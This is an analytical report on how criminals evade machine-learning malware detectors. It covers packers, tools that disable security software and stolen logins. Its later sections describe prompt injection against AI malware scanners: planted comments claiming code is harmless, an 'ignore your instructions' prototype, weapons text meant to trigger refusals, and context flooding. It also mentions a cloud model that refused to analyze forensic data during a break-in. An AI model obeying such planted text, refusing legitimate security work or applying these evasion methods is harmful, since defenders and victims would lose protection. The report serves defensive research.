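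The researchers then packed their own programs with nine widely used packers. This gave them more than 340,000 packed files, each known to be harmless or malicious. They trained sets of decision trees on static features and varied which packed files they used for training.

| Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packed malware, but no packed harmless programs | Packed harmless programs | Flagged nearly all of them |
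| Harmless programs from four packers, malware from the other five | The same packers, swapped | At most 13% correct |
| Files from eight of the nine packers | Harmless programs from the ninth | Flagged 5% to 83%, depending on the packer |
| Files from all nine packers | Packed malware from real customers | Missed about 42% |

In the first two experiments the model had learned to recognize packers instead of malware. It did better, with error rates of 11 to 12 percent, when its training data contained harmless and malicious files from the same packers. It improved because most packers leave traces of the original program. One common packer, for example, keeps a single imported function from each software library that the program uses. Such traces help to separate harmless files from malicious ones, but they reveal little about what a program does.

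Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that leaves almost no traces, because it encrypts the whole program and gives every file the same outer layer. The model still classified 73 percent of these files correctly, but mainly because the harmless programs tended to be larger. On a balanced collection, without the features for file size and randomness, it did no better than chance. A criminal could write a packer like this without knowing anything about the detector's model.

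Packed malware was also easy to alter further. The researchers picked byte sequences and text that were more common in harmless programs and added them to 2,494 malicious files that the model had caught. With an average of about 34 additions per file, 2,483 of them got past it. Skylight Cyber had used a similar method against Cylance, with text from a game.

Off-the-shelf packing worked less well against commercial products. In February 2019 the team submitted packed files to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six products that relied on machine learning and static features. These products missed 9 to 34 percent of the packed malware, but they flagged 67 to 92 percent of the harmless packed programs. Customers probably saw fewer false alarms because they run the complete products. To reduce these false alarms, a vendor has to let through more packed files, some of them malicious.

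Later studies also found that the packer matters. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), which used real malware from a commercial feed, found that static models handled off-the-shelf packers but warned that newer packers could specifically target these models. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined a static model trained only on packed files. Its most influential features were traces of digital certificates and certain pieces of text, which the harmless files had and the malware mostly lacked. Criminals can obtain certificates for their malware, as the makers of the LockerGoga ransomware did.

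### Cerber

In 2017, the year in which McAfee predicted an arms race over machine learning, the security company Trend Micro reported that the Cerber ransomware had begun to evade machine-learning defenses. Victims received an email linking to a self-extracting archive, a file that unpacks its own contents. The archive held a short script, a small program library and what looked like a settings file with the malicious code encrypted inside. The script started the library, which decrypted the code and ran it. The code stopped if it found signs of a sandbox, analysis tools or certain antivirus products. Otherwise it placed Cerber inside a normal Windows process.

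According to Trend Micro, this arrangement was hard for static models to detect because self-extracting archives all have a similar structure, whatever they contain, and the library was too simple to look suspicious. Cerber's developers had divided the program so that no single file contained much for a static model to detect. Placing the code inside a normal process could also help it evade behavior monitoring. None of this required gradients, a surrogate model or even queries.

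Cerber could already hide inside another process before its developers added a separate loader, so Trend Micro's analysts inferred that the new packaging "could be said to be designed" to evade machine learning. The developers may simply have wanted to get past signatures. The packaging also gave other defenses ways to detect it, since an unencrypted library is easy to write a signature for and an archive with a fixed structure is easy to recognize. Trend Micro had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sold a product with several such layers, but the reasoning is sound.

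### Switching off the security software

Packing can make a ransomware file look harmless, but the program still has to change a great many files in a short time, which is conspicuous. To avoid detection, many gangs now disable the security software just before they start encrypting.

In March 2026 ESET published research on almost 90 tools that criminals were using to disable security software. Of these, 54 exploit a vulnerable driver. Drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they have more power than ordinary programs. The attacker installs a genuine driver with a known flaw and uses the flaw to shut down security processes that Windows would otherwise protect. Another seven tools are scripts that misuse Windows' own administrative commands, and 15 are free programs, mostly made for removing hidden malware, that can also shut down security software. A smaller group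 freezes the software or blocks its connection to the vendor's servers instead of shutting it down.

Tools that disable security software shut off its signatures, static model and behavior monitoring together, whereas an adversarial example gets one file past one model. But an attacker must already have administrator-level control of the computer to use them, so they don't help the attacker get in. They also don't affect defenses elsewhere, such as a network detector or analysts who notice that a computer has stopped reporting.

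ESET's researchers gave mainly economic reasons why gangs don't make the ransomware itself harder to detect. Gangs that rent out ransomware produce new versions often, and would have to check each one against every major security product. Security software might still detect a well-packed version in memory or when it started changing files. Using a separate tool to disable security software lets the developers keep the ransomware simple. The criminals who rent the ransomware usually choose this tool themselves. Many adapt free code that researchers have published, and others buy a finished product for hundreds to thousands of dollars.

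Some gangs don't choose carefully among tools for disabling security software. One, called Warlock, has brought dozens to a single intrusion and tried them until one worked. According to ESET, "all the sophisticated defense-evasion techniques" have moved into these tools, whose makers use commercial packers, encrypted components and scrambled code. Criminals therefore still work to evade detectors, but they do it to hide a small tool that runs briefly. ESET can count only the tools it has found, so the real number is probably higher.

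Defenders can block drivers that criminals often misuse, though ordinary business software may depend on the same ones. Blocking also happens late, when the attacker is usually seconds from starting the encryption and can try another tool. Checking certificates may not help either, because in 2025 Check Point showed that criminals had made more than 2,500 variants of one vulnerable driver, all with digital signatures that Windows accepted.

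### Logging in

A criminal with a working username and password may need no malware, so a malware detector has nothing to detect. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82 percent of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free. Attackers used valid logins, approved connections between online services and other routes that victims' systems trusted. They also moved through cloud services and unmanaged devices to avoid well-protected computers. The figure excludes any malware that CrowdStrike's products missed, and "malware-free" covers more than stolen logins.

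Companies that investigate break-ins disagree about how often they start with a login. Sophos (2026) traced 67 percent of the incidents it investigated to identity-related attacks, based on 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025 (BusinessDay, 2026). This broad category includes stolen and guessed passwords, phishing for logins, stolen session tokens (which keep a user logged in) and the abuse of trusted partners' access (ITECS, *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026*). In a separate survey of IT and security leaders in 17 countries, Sophos (2026) found that 79 percent of ransomware attacks had begun with compromised identities, but this figure is based on what the victims believed had happened.

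*M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations by the Google-owned firm Mandiant in 2025, found that attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, according to SecurityWeek's breakdown. The telecoms company Verizon's yearly report, which draws on many organizations' data, also ranked exploits first, for the first time in its 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) attributes part of the fall in Verizon's figure for misused logins to a change of method.

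| Investigator | Login-related entry | Exploited software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 67% (broad category) | 16% |
| Mandiant | 9% stolen logins, 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing | 32% |
| Verizon | 13% misused logins | 31%, up from 20% a year earlier |

Even if all of Mandiant's phishing cases had been attempts to steal logins, the three login-related figures would total 26 percent, less than the share for exploits. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that most intruders simply log in. Attackers who exploit a flaw in a company's server also don't have to get a file past a malware model to get in, though they may have to if they install malware afterwards.

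Criminals who use stolen logins still face some defenses. They may first need a phishing page, though simple tricks such as a blurred logo often confuse the software that detects those pages. They can avoid that step by guessing passwords, and Sophos found that attackers got in through automated guessing in 15.6 percent of its cases. Once a criminal has a working password, the company's best chances of stopping them are a second login check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, or software that detects when someone uses an account differently from its owner.

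### What a computed attack has to beat

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, argued that building a tool to generate varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to detect takes more work than the optimization. In a Twitter exchange in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he bet that Sophos would block most published attacks "within a few hours" if someone used them on a large scale. He said the attacker would then have to rewrite the program that generates the files, and that machine learning would not help with that.

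Suppose that building such a tool costs $20,000, that half of its files get through, and that the vendor learns to recognize them after ten intrusions. The attacker gets five successes at $4,000 each. A disabling tool bought for $2,000, a price within the range ESET reports, would cost $400 per success if it also worked in five of ten intrusions. Both attackers also pay for access to the victim's network, so the comparison leaves that cost out. The first tool would match the $400 only if the vendor took 100 intrusions to recognize its files. If optimization accounted for $1,000 of the $20,000, a better algorithm could save at most a twentieth of the cost.

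These figures are invented apart from the price range, and nobody has tested Berlin's bet. But laboratory work supports his point about shared features. When Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector on altered malware, they suspected that it had learned to recognize traces left by their editing tool.

Battista Biggio, who had worked on such attacks for about a decade, partly agreed with Sophos. He replied that an automated search over realistic changes to a file could still reveal blind spots in complex systems. He added that his group had never tried to defeat a complete antivirus product, but had wanted to show that models reading a program's raw bytes were much less secure than other designs. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of attacks at scale, whereas the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle.

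Computed attacks are most likely to be worthwhile for intruders who need to stay hidden for a long time. A spy who needs a file to work only once doesn't care whether the vendor would recognize later copies, and wants to avoid the attention that disabling security software would attract. Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, but for 122 days in espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. The North Korean workers have an easier way to stay hidden, however, because their employers give them logins.

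### What hardening is worth to the defender

Defenders also have to compare costs. When all errors cost the same, hardening a model against adversarial examples pays, by the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, only if it loses less accuracy than *A* × *p*, where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* the share of inputs that are adversarial. Their full equation puts separate prices on an ordinary error, *cₙ*, and a missed attack, *cₐ*. If hardening loses *z* of accuracy and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the expected cost per input is:

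- ordinary model: *cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *cₐp*
- hardened model: *cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *cₐp*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Setting the two costs equal and canceling the errors that both models make leaves:

*cₐp*(*A* − *z*) = *cₙ*(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is what hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. Solving for *z* gives the limit:

*z* = *cₐpA* / (*cₙ*(1 − *p*) + *cₐp*)

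The simplified equation printed in the paper appears to lack a factor of *z* in one term, so using the two costs above is safer. With equal costs, the limit is *A* × *p*, or 0.95 percentage points for a model with 95 percent accuracy when 1 percent of its inputs are attacks. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit is 0.095 / (0.99 + 0.1), or about 8.7 points.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Missed attack costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
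|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

Raff and colleagues think a bank can lose much more when its model wrongly approves a fraudster's loan than when it wrongly approves an ordinary one. An ordinary borrower may still repay, or a court may force repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

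A loss of 0.95 points means 9,500 more errors in every million files. If most were false alarms, a malware detector would raise several times as many as the 1,000 per million that the EMBER model's stricter threshold allows. Hardening also makes training more expensive. If all errors cost the same, each must cost at least *D* / (*Ap* − *z*) for hardening to break even, where *D* is the extra training cost per input. If hardening loses half a point and the extra training costs $1 million, spread over 100 million files, the break-even cost is $0.01 / 0.0045, or about $2.20 per error.

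The company that trains the detector usually doesn't pay for a missed attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a customer that pays a ransom after its detector fails. The contract usually protects the vendor, which loses very little and might earn money by helping with the recovery. A customer who loses ten times as much from a missed attack as from an ordinary error would accept a drop of 8.7 points, while a vendor that loses about the same from both would accept at most 0.95. The vendor also risks its reputation, which narrows the gap.

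Raff and colleagues' equation also assumes that an attack the hardened model stops does no harm. If some of the stopped criminals get in by another route, each stopped attack saves, on average, only part of *cₐ*. Suppose a missed attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, but nine in ten stopped attackers get in with a stolen login or a disabling tool instead. Stopping an attack then saves, on average, no more than the cost of one ordinary error, and the limit falls from 8.7 points back to 0.95.

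## Language models as targets and as tools, 2025–2026

By 2025 security companies were giving suspicious files to language models as well as to these detectors. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read code and answer questions about it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which the model examined a file with the same tools as a human analyst and could run commands on a computer. Attackers responded by writing messages to these models inside their malware.

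### Why a model can mistake a file for instructions

A sentence inside a program has little effect on a detector that reads only numbers, but it can influence a language model, whose instructions are also text. In the typical scanner described in JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, the operator writes a short instruction telling the model to act as a malware analyst and say whether the file is dangerous, and the scanner pastes the file in after it. The model receives both as one run of text and cannot reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins. Because its developers trained it to follow instructions, a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction can change its answer, an attack known as prompt injection.

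Attackers often put the text in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. A comment can't break the malware, whereas some of Anderson and colleagues' altered Windows programs stopped working. Planted text meets the first two of Pierazzi and colleagues' requirements for a real attack, since anyone can add it and the program still does its job. It does badly on the other two because a person who opens the file will probably notice it, and a clean-up tool can delete comments before the model sees the file. Encrypting the text wouldn't help, because the model couldn't read it either.

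### Messages to the analyst

FRUITSHELL, from January 2025, is the first of the malware families that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, tracks for this technique. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes it as a simple script that connects a victim's computer to the attacker, who can then control it. Its author named the variables after fruit and put a two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI systems. The comment claimed that the script only did some harmless arithmetic and needed no analysis, but the script contained no such arithmetic.

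Over the next 15 months Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection. Phishers had copied block lists from kit to kit in much the same way. The copying doesn't show that the comment worked, since anyone can paste two lines without testing them.

Koi Security found a similar message in a package on npm, a public library from which programmers download JavaScript components. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and contained a line urging the reader to accept the code as legitimate and already tested. The program never used that line. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package was uploaded in February 2024 and had 18,988 downloads by December 2025, though the planted line may have been added in a later version. The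 package's long survival doesn't show that the line fooled anyone, because a language model may not have examined the package before Koi Security's engine did. The planted line triggered that engine's detection.

The prototype in MITRE's catalogue came to light in June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal. Its author apparently called it Skynet. It looked for sandboxes, read files that can hold login keys, and set up an anonymous network connection, but it printed what it collected instead of sending it anywhere. The planted text told the model to ignore its instructions, take on an unrelated task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. Hendrik de Bruin, head of a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack that the malware was far below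 the standard of state hackers.

Check Point Research expected many more attempts, though a failed message in unfinished malware is weak evidence of a threat. Malware authors had invented hundreds of ways to evade or escape sandboxes, and Check Point predicted they would develop hundreds of techniques against AI systems that analyze malware. Like most of the earlier forecasters, it gave no date.

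### Refusals and flooding

In 2026 attackers tried to make language models refuse to analyze malicious code. In June Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described malicious code that began with a long comment containing text about nuclear and biological weapons and fake system instructions, the standing orders an operator gives a model. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the campaign, called Hades, the attackers wanted the comment to trigger the model's safety rules, so that it would refuse before reaching the malicious code further down.

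Another package exploited the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that the package's main file repeated a short, agreeable phrase tens of thousands of times ahead of the malicious script. A three-word phrase repeated 40,000 times comes to 120,000 words. A scanner that can't fit the whole file into the window has to cut or split it, and if it keeps only the beginning, the model never receives the script. Socket reports that the package also used planted instructions, text meant to trigger safety rules, and scrambled code.

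The refusal trick then appeared in an operation against Ukraine. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, sent a script that downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contained a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. The press reported the discovery at the end of August (e.g. Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*), and ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET inferred that the group expected its target to use an AI scanner, and noted that in other recent attacks the group had checked whether analysts' tools were running. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group could have done it just in case the target used a scanner. The comment is evidence that UAC-0099 hoped to stop an AI scanner, but it does not show that one ever stopped.

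A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner lets a file through when the model gives no verdict. If the scanner instead sent such files to a sandbox or a human analyst, the comment would bring the file more scrutiny. Refusals also delay defenders when nobody has planted text to trigger them. In July 2026, during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's main cloud language model refused to analyze the forensic data, according to Cisco Talos.

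### The Talos count

By July 2026, Talos had found 84 distinct samples in four families. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos uses to collect them. The toolkit applies up to 24 filters to records about files, such as extracted text, sandbox behavior and antivirus labels, and never opens or runs the files themselves. One filter looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems.

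The count therefore depends on which phrases the filter covers and which files people submitted. It is also a count of files, and one author can make dozens for a single campaign. The 84 samples span 19 months, an average of between four and five a month. Check Point Research had expected hundreds of techniques, and a year later Talos described four families.

Some of the newer messages are more elaborate than FRUITSHELL's. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, mentions "template spraying", in which attackers tailor the text to particular language models. In addition to using text, MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families, abuses vulnerable drivers to disable endpoint detection and response software.

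Talos also tested the planted text, and the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of runs. That rate is only for the best techniques, although Cadieux, summarizing the study for Talos's newsletter, applies it to the techniques in general. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so by the cost-per-success rule even a technique that works one time in 30 could be worth adding. But the rule assumes that a failed attempt does the attacker no further harm. If the text makes a file easier to catch, as it did for the npm package, an attacker may do better without it.

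### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tests that possibility. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers, and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers flagged a script containing thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems in several languages. They found it during a surge of scripts that used the platform to relay internet traffic.

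The researchers took 100 scripts confirmed as malicious or abusive, added notices claiming that the code was safe, and used seven language models to assess them. Some were cheap, fast models and others were their makers' flagships. An early round of 2,700 queries used short excerpts with the notices at the top, which raised detection for most of the cheap models. The main experiment made 18,400 queries, scattered the notices through whole scripts, and varied their number and language.

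The notices affected the models very differently. With up to 20 notices, one cheap model's detection rate fell from 90 to 67 percent. With 1,000 notices, another cheap model flagged 91 percent of the scripts as malicious, and one flagship model's rate rose from 67 to 76 percent. Notices in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 points, while some models were more likely to accept notices in Estonian.

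| Scripts | Share the models detected |
|---|---|
| All, without added notices | 67.3% on average |
| Notices made up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices made up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 kilobytes | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 megabytes, with or without notices | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concluded that notices work best when they are a tiny part of the file, but the last two rows suggest that the fall from 67.3 to 53.3 percent may come largely from file size. If a notice is 100 bytes long, twenty of them take up 2 kilobytes, which is less than 1 percent only of files larger than 200 kilobytes. The low-percentage group therefore contains mostly large files, which the models often missed even without notices, while the high-percentage group contains mostly small ones, which they nearly always caught. A fair comparison would use files of the same size. In one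 such size group, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 points.

The models failed on large files because a few harmful lines sat among thousands of lines from legitimate software libraries. Some of the code didn't fit into the context window, and the models missed harmful lines even in code that did. This resembles the "good word" attacks on spam filters and the game text that fooled Cylance's product, except that the padding here is ordinary code that many programs need anyway.

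All 100 scripts were malicious, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100 percent. The researchers wrote the notices themselves and shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' limits. An attacker who refined a message against one model might do better, and template spraying may be a step toward that.

With 1,000 notices, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. A system that blocks a script only after a clear verdict might have let these scripts run, even though the models had not classified them as safe.

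### Keeping the file's text out of the instructions

Talos recommends that security teams keep language models in their systems but treat the text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Better wording in the scanner's prompt can't guarantee this because, as ESET points out, today's models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The software around the model has to help keep the two separate.

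Cloudflare suggests removing comments before the model sees the code. This would work against FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker but not against the prototype Check Point described or the npm package, which store their messages as data. For large files, Cloudflare advises showing the model the working code first and leaving out library code and boilerplate. It also found that models gave better answers to specific questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page, than to a general question about abuse.

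Another defense is to search for the message and treat it as a warning sign. The text must be readable to affect the model, so an ordinary search program can find it too. Fetterman recommends this because planted text is always detectable. Signatures suit messages that attackers copy word for word. But harmless AI software also contains instructions written for language models, and Cloudflare warns about mistaking it for an attack. It is safer to treat a match as a reason for closer inspection than as proof of an attack.

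Asking the model more than once might also help. If a message has a 35 percent chance of fooling a model and the scanner needs three "harmless" answers in a row to pass a file, the chance falls to 0.35³, or about 4 percent, if the answers are independent. But the same model reading the same message will tend to make the same mistake, so three different models would protect better than three runs of one. They would also cost more and raise more false alarms.

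### Has AI made computed evasion cheap?

Berlin's main objection to computed attacks was the work of building a tool that keeps producing varied malware. Language models could reduce that work by writing the code. If a language model cut the cost of the hypothetical tool from $20,000 to $2,000, each success would cost $400, the same as with the purchased tool for disabling security software. The attacker could also cheaply rebuild the malware generator whenever vendors learned to recognize its files.

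Generated malware has had only modest success in published tests so far. In one test described by the security company xorlab, about 8 percent of samples got past Microsoft Defender, and the rate dropped quickly when a sample had to get past several products. Ordinary packing did at least as well against commercial products in a 2019 experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues, though the products, years and testing methods differ.

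A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who tests in private. If each sample has an independent 8 percent chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98 percent. But security products often send suspicious files to the vendor's servers, so the vendor may see the failed samples before one succeeds. xorlab adds that researchers have used language models to disguise existing malware, for example by splitting up text and renaming variables, and that this rarely defeats software that watches behavior. It considers the automation new, but not the evasion methods.

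In *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, the security company Netskope describes getting GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to write code for hiding inside another program's process and for shutting down security software, both methods criminals had long used. PolySwarm's *Rise of the AI-Enabled Malware* (2025) includes PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that uses a language model to disguise its own code. Such malware needs access to a model while it runs, so defenders can look for the connection and the model's provider may be able to block it.

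The case closest to the old predictions is a real attacker's laboratory, described in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). The attacker used AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, to develop malware and test it against endpoint security. The lab's generator produced custom Windows programs and had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. Aviatrix reports that the attacker repeatedly refined the malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

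An attacker who builds a file, tests it against a product and uses the result to build the next one is running a search, much like the one Xu and colleagues ran against PDF detectors. Their search made random changes, whereas here a language model helped write the changes. Whether the files count as adversarial examples depends on which part of the product the search defeated. Endpoint security combines learned models with signatures and rules about behavior, and a file that passes has evaded all of them. The number of modules measures the attacker's effort, not how many files got through.

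Sophos's customers have seen little of this. Its analysts tagged 86 cases as involving AI in the year to June 29, 2026, and Sophos reviewed them and confirmed 34 as hostile use of AI. Nearly all of those involved fake AI software, which people install because they want the real product. The company found four more cases through other investigations, and in one the attacker had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to help evade detection.

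### Twelve of 405

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches real targets. It collected 405 files in which AI played some part, from programs that use a language model while running to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their names. It searched the records of customers' computers for each file's fingerprint and found 12 of the files, or 3 percent. A search of files that customers' security products had sent for analysis found between 15 and 20.

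Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name. Many of the demonstrations attacked only the computer they ran on, and some ransomware demanded payment to an address that nobody can withdraw money from.

The 12 files belonged to five families. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think a language model helped write, all built within six days in January 2025. FunkSec turned off Windows' built-in antivirus with standard administrative commands. The most widespread file, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organizations. Its valid digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it, but the product detected that the signer was unusual and that the contents looked packed or encrypted. Unit 42 reports that the company's products detected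 all 12 files and concludes that "The AI component does not evade detection."

The 3 percent is probably too low. The records of customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so a file that first appeared later couldn't show up in them. If half of the 405 files were that recent, the 12 would be about 6 percent of the rest. The fingerprint search would find a known file even if it had run without raising an alarm. But any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so the search would miss an attacker who used a language model to make a new version for each victim. Malware that a model wrote without leaving any sign of it would not be in the collection.

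None of this evidence shows the limit of what attackers can do at the end of 2026. Language models have become much better at programming since Unit 42's records ended, and the laboratory that Sophos found became known a year later.

### Measured against the old forecasts

Planted text partly fulfills McAfee's forecast for 2018, since attackers are trying to disrupt the models that defenders use. But FRUITSHELL appeared seven years after 2018 and two years after Gartner's deadline. It also used none of Gartner's three methods, unless "adversarial samples" includes a handwritten false comment. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks on AI's vulnerabilities to become more typical. These attacks have become more common from a starting point near zero, but 84 files in 19 months is far from typical. Attackers did not need to compute the planted text, and it works on a kind of model that forecasters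 around 2017 did not have in mind.

The other development, which includes FunkSec and the evasion laboratory, fits McAfee's and IBM's forecast that criminals would use machine learning as a tool, though it again came years late. There is weaker support for the forecast that attackers would compute evasions with little effort. The laboratory is one confirmed attempt, and it resembles the probing from outside that McAfee expected. It would be better evidence if some of its files were found on victims' computers after getting past a product that stopped the unmodified malware.

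## What the cases share and what attack papers can predict

Researchers and contest entrants carried out the attacks in four of the seven cases below, and real attackers, some never identified, carried out those in the other three.

| Case | Attacker | Access | Method | Effort | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attacks, 2016–2018 | Academic and company researchers | From the whole model down to verdicts only | Gradients and automated search | Up to six days of computing or 50,000 queries | None |
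| Cylance, 2019 | Two security researchers | Whole model, taken from a purchased copy | Text copied from a game | Taking the product apart, then pasting | None known |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Two security researchers | Scores in email headers | Words picked with a copied model | Collecting scored emails and training the copy | None known |
| Contests, 2019–2022 | Volunteers | Whole models in 2019, later verdicts or scores | Mostly hand-made disguises | Days to weeks | None |
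| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Criminals | Probably none | Blurred, cropped or missing logos | Simple image editing | Not measured |
| Poisoned data, 2012–2018 | Spammers and unknown others | Public channels for reports and files | False reports and doctored harmless files | Bulk submissions | False alarms for hundreds of thousands of Microsoft customers |
| Planted text, 2025–2026 | Criminals and a Russia-aligned group | None needed | Written comments, often copied | As little as two pasted lines | None traced to the text |

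The real attackers had the least access and chose methods that need almost none. Lack of access doesn't fully explain that choice, though, because people with access often didn't use it. Ashkenazy and Zini had extracted Cylance's entire model but still attacked it by pasting in text from a game. The first entrants to reach a perfect score in the 2019 contest also had whole models and didn't use gradients.

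The harm column reflects the attackers' motives as much as their methods. Pearce and Landers didn't want to rob anyone, but their emails might have done damage if a criminal had sent them.

Two cases don't fit the pattern well. The doctored files sent to Microsoft most resembled the attacks in research papers and caused the worst harm in the table, but they fooled a signature-writing program, which few papers on adversarial examples would have identified as a target. In the 2022 face-recognition contest, the top two entries used computed changes, but the inputs were images.

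### Why the papers misled forecasters

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defenses mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. Apruzzese and colleagues later measured how far the research was from practice. They found that 88 of the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 dealt with attacks on machine-learning models or defenses against them.

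| What the 88 papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Focused on attacks, not defenses | 72% |
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Tested on images | 63% |
| Dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Tested a real system | 20% |
| Never mentioned costs | 27% |

Five percent of the 88 papers is about four in three years, at security conferences. Results on images carry over poorly to malware, because malware has to keep working after every change, and results on deep learning carry over poorly to detectors made of decision trees. Apruzzese and colleagues consider each paper correct individually and blame the blind spots on the direction of the field.

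The preference for images can't explain the earliest forecasts, because those by McAfee and by Brundage and colleagues predate all 88 papers. Brundage and colleagues also cited attacks on malware and PDF detectors, which were the right kind of target. They lacked evidence that a criminal would choose such an attack over packing the file, and the later papers wouldn't have supplied much of it. More than half tried to measure some of what an attack requires, but they often left out the time and skill of the people involved.

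Publication widens the gap between research and practice because it tends to favor attacks that criminals have little reason to use. Conferences select attacks that are new and work, while criminals want the cheapest one that works, even if it is 20 years old. A paper reporting that packing hides malware would have little chance of acceptance, but a new attack can be published even if it costs a hundred times as much as packing.

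Some attack researchers wanted work closer to practice. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, a researcher at Google, judged attacks by whether they offered new ideas, targeted a real system and made realistic assumptions about the attacker. He urged colleagues to try attacking real malware detectors, where an attacker gets almost no queries and doesn't know the features or the model. A forecaster using such work would also have to ask whether the attack is better than the attacker's other options.

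*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers expect a defense to withstand even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but let an attack rest on generous assumptions. Its example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a learned monitor. The employee has the monitor's model and, in the harder version of the attack, about 30 percent of a week's access log, or 24,749 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 entries. Someone in the IT department might get the rest, but could also bypass the monitor altogether.

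Attack papers describe many successful attacks and hardly any successful defenses, and the defenders in them seldom respond while an attack is under way. Forecasters who read these papers are therefore prone to overestimate how much criminals want to use an attack and underestimate what a security company would do about it.

Later reviews found similar gaps. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers attacks on models that read rows of features, as many malware detectors do. It checks studies against eight practical criteria, and most studies address around four. Only 15 tested whether an attack on one model also worked on another, which matters to a criminal whose victims use different products. Research on defense is no closer to practice. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews 289 publications on generative adversarial networks, which are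 pairs of models that learn by competing, and none reported sustained use in real operations.

### Estimating the chance of a recorded attack

A published attack turns up in a real incident only if several conditions hold. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured.

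| Condition | Computed evasion of a malware detector | Text planted for an AI scanner |
|---|---|---|
| The attack can work on real files | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The detector is the attacker's main obstacle | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| No cheaper method would do instead | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The attacker gets the feedback the attack needs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Somebody recognizes the attack and reports it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All five | about 0.4% | about 17% |

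For computed evasion, the product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00405, or about 0.4 percent. Laboratory papers are good evidence for the 0.9 but for little else in the column. A forecast based on the 0.9 alone would be 90 percent, more than 200 times too high if the other numbers are right. The 0.5 allows for intruders who log in with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in a server. The 0.1 is low because packing and tools that disable security software still work.

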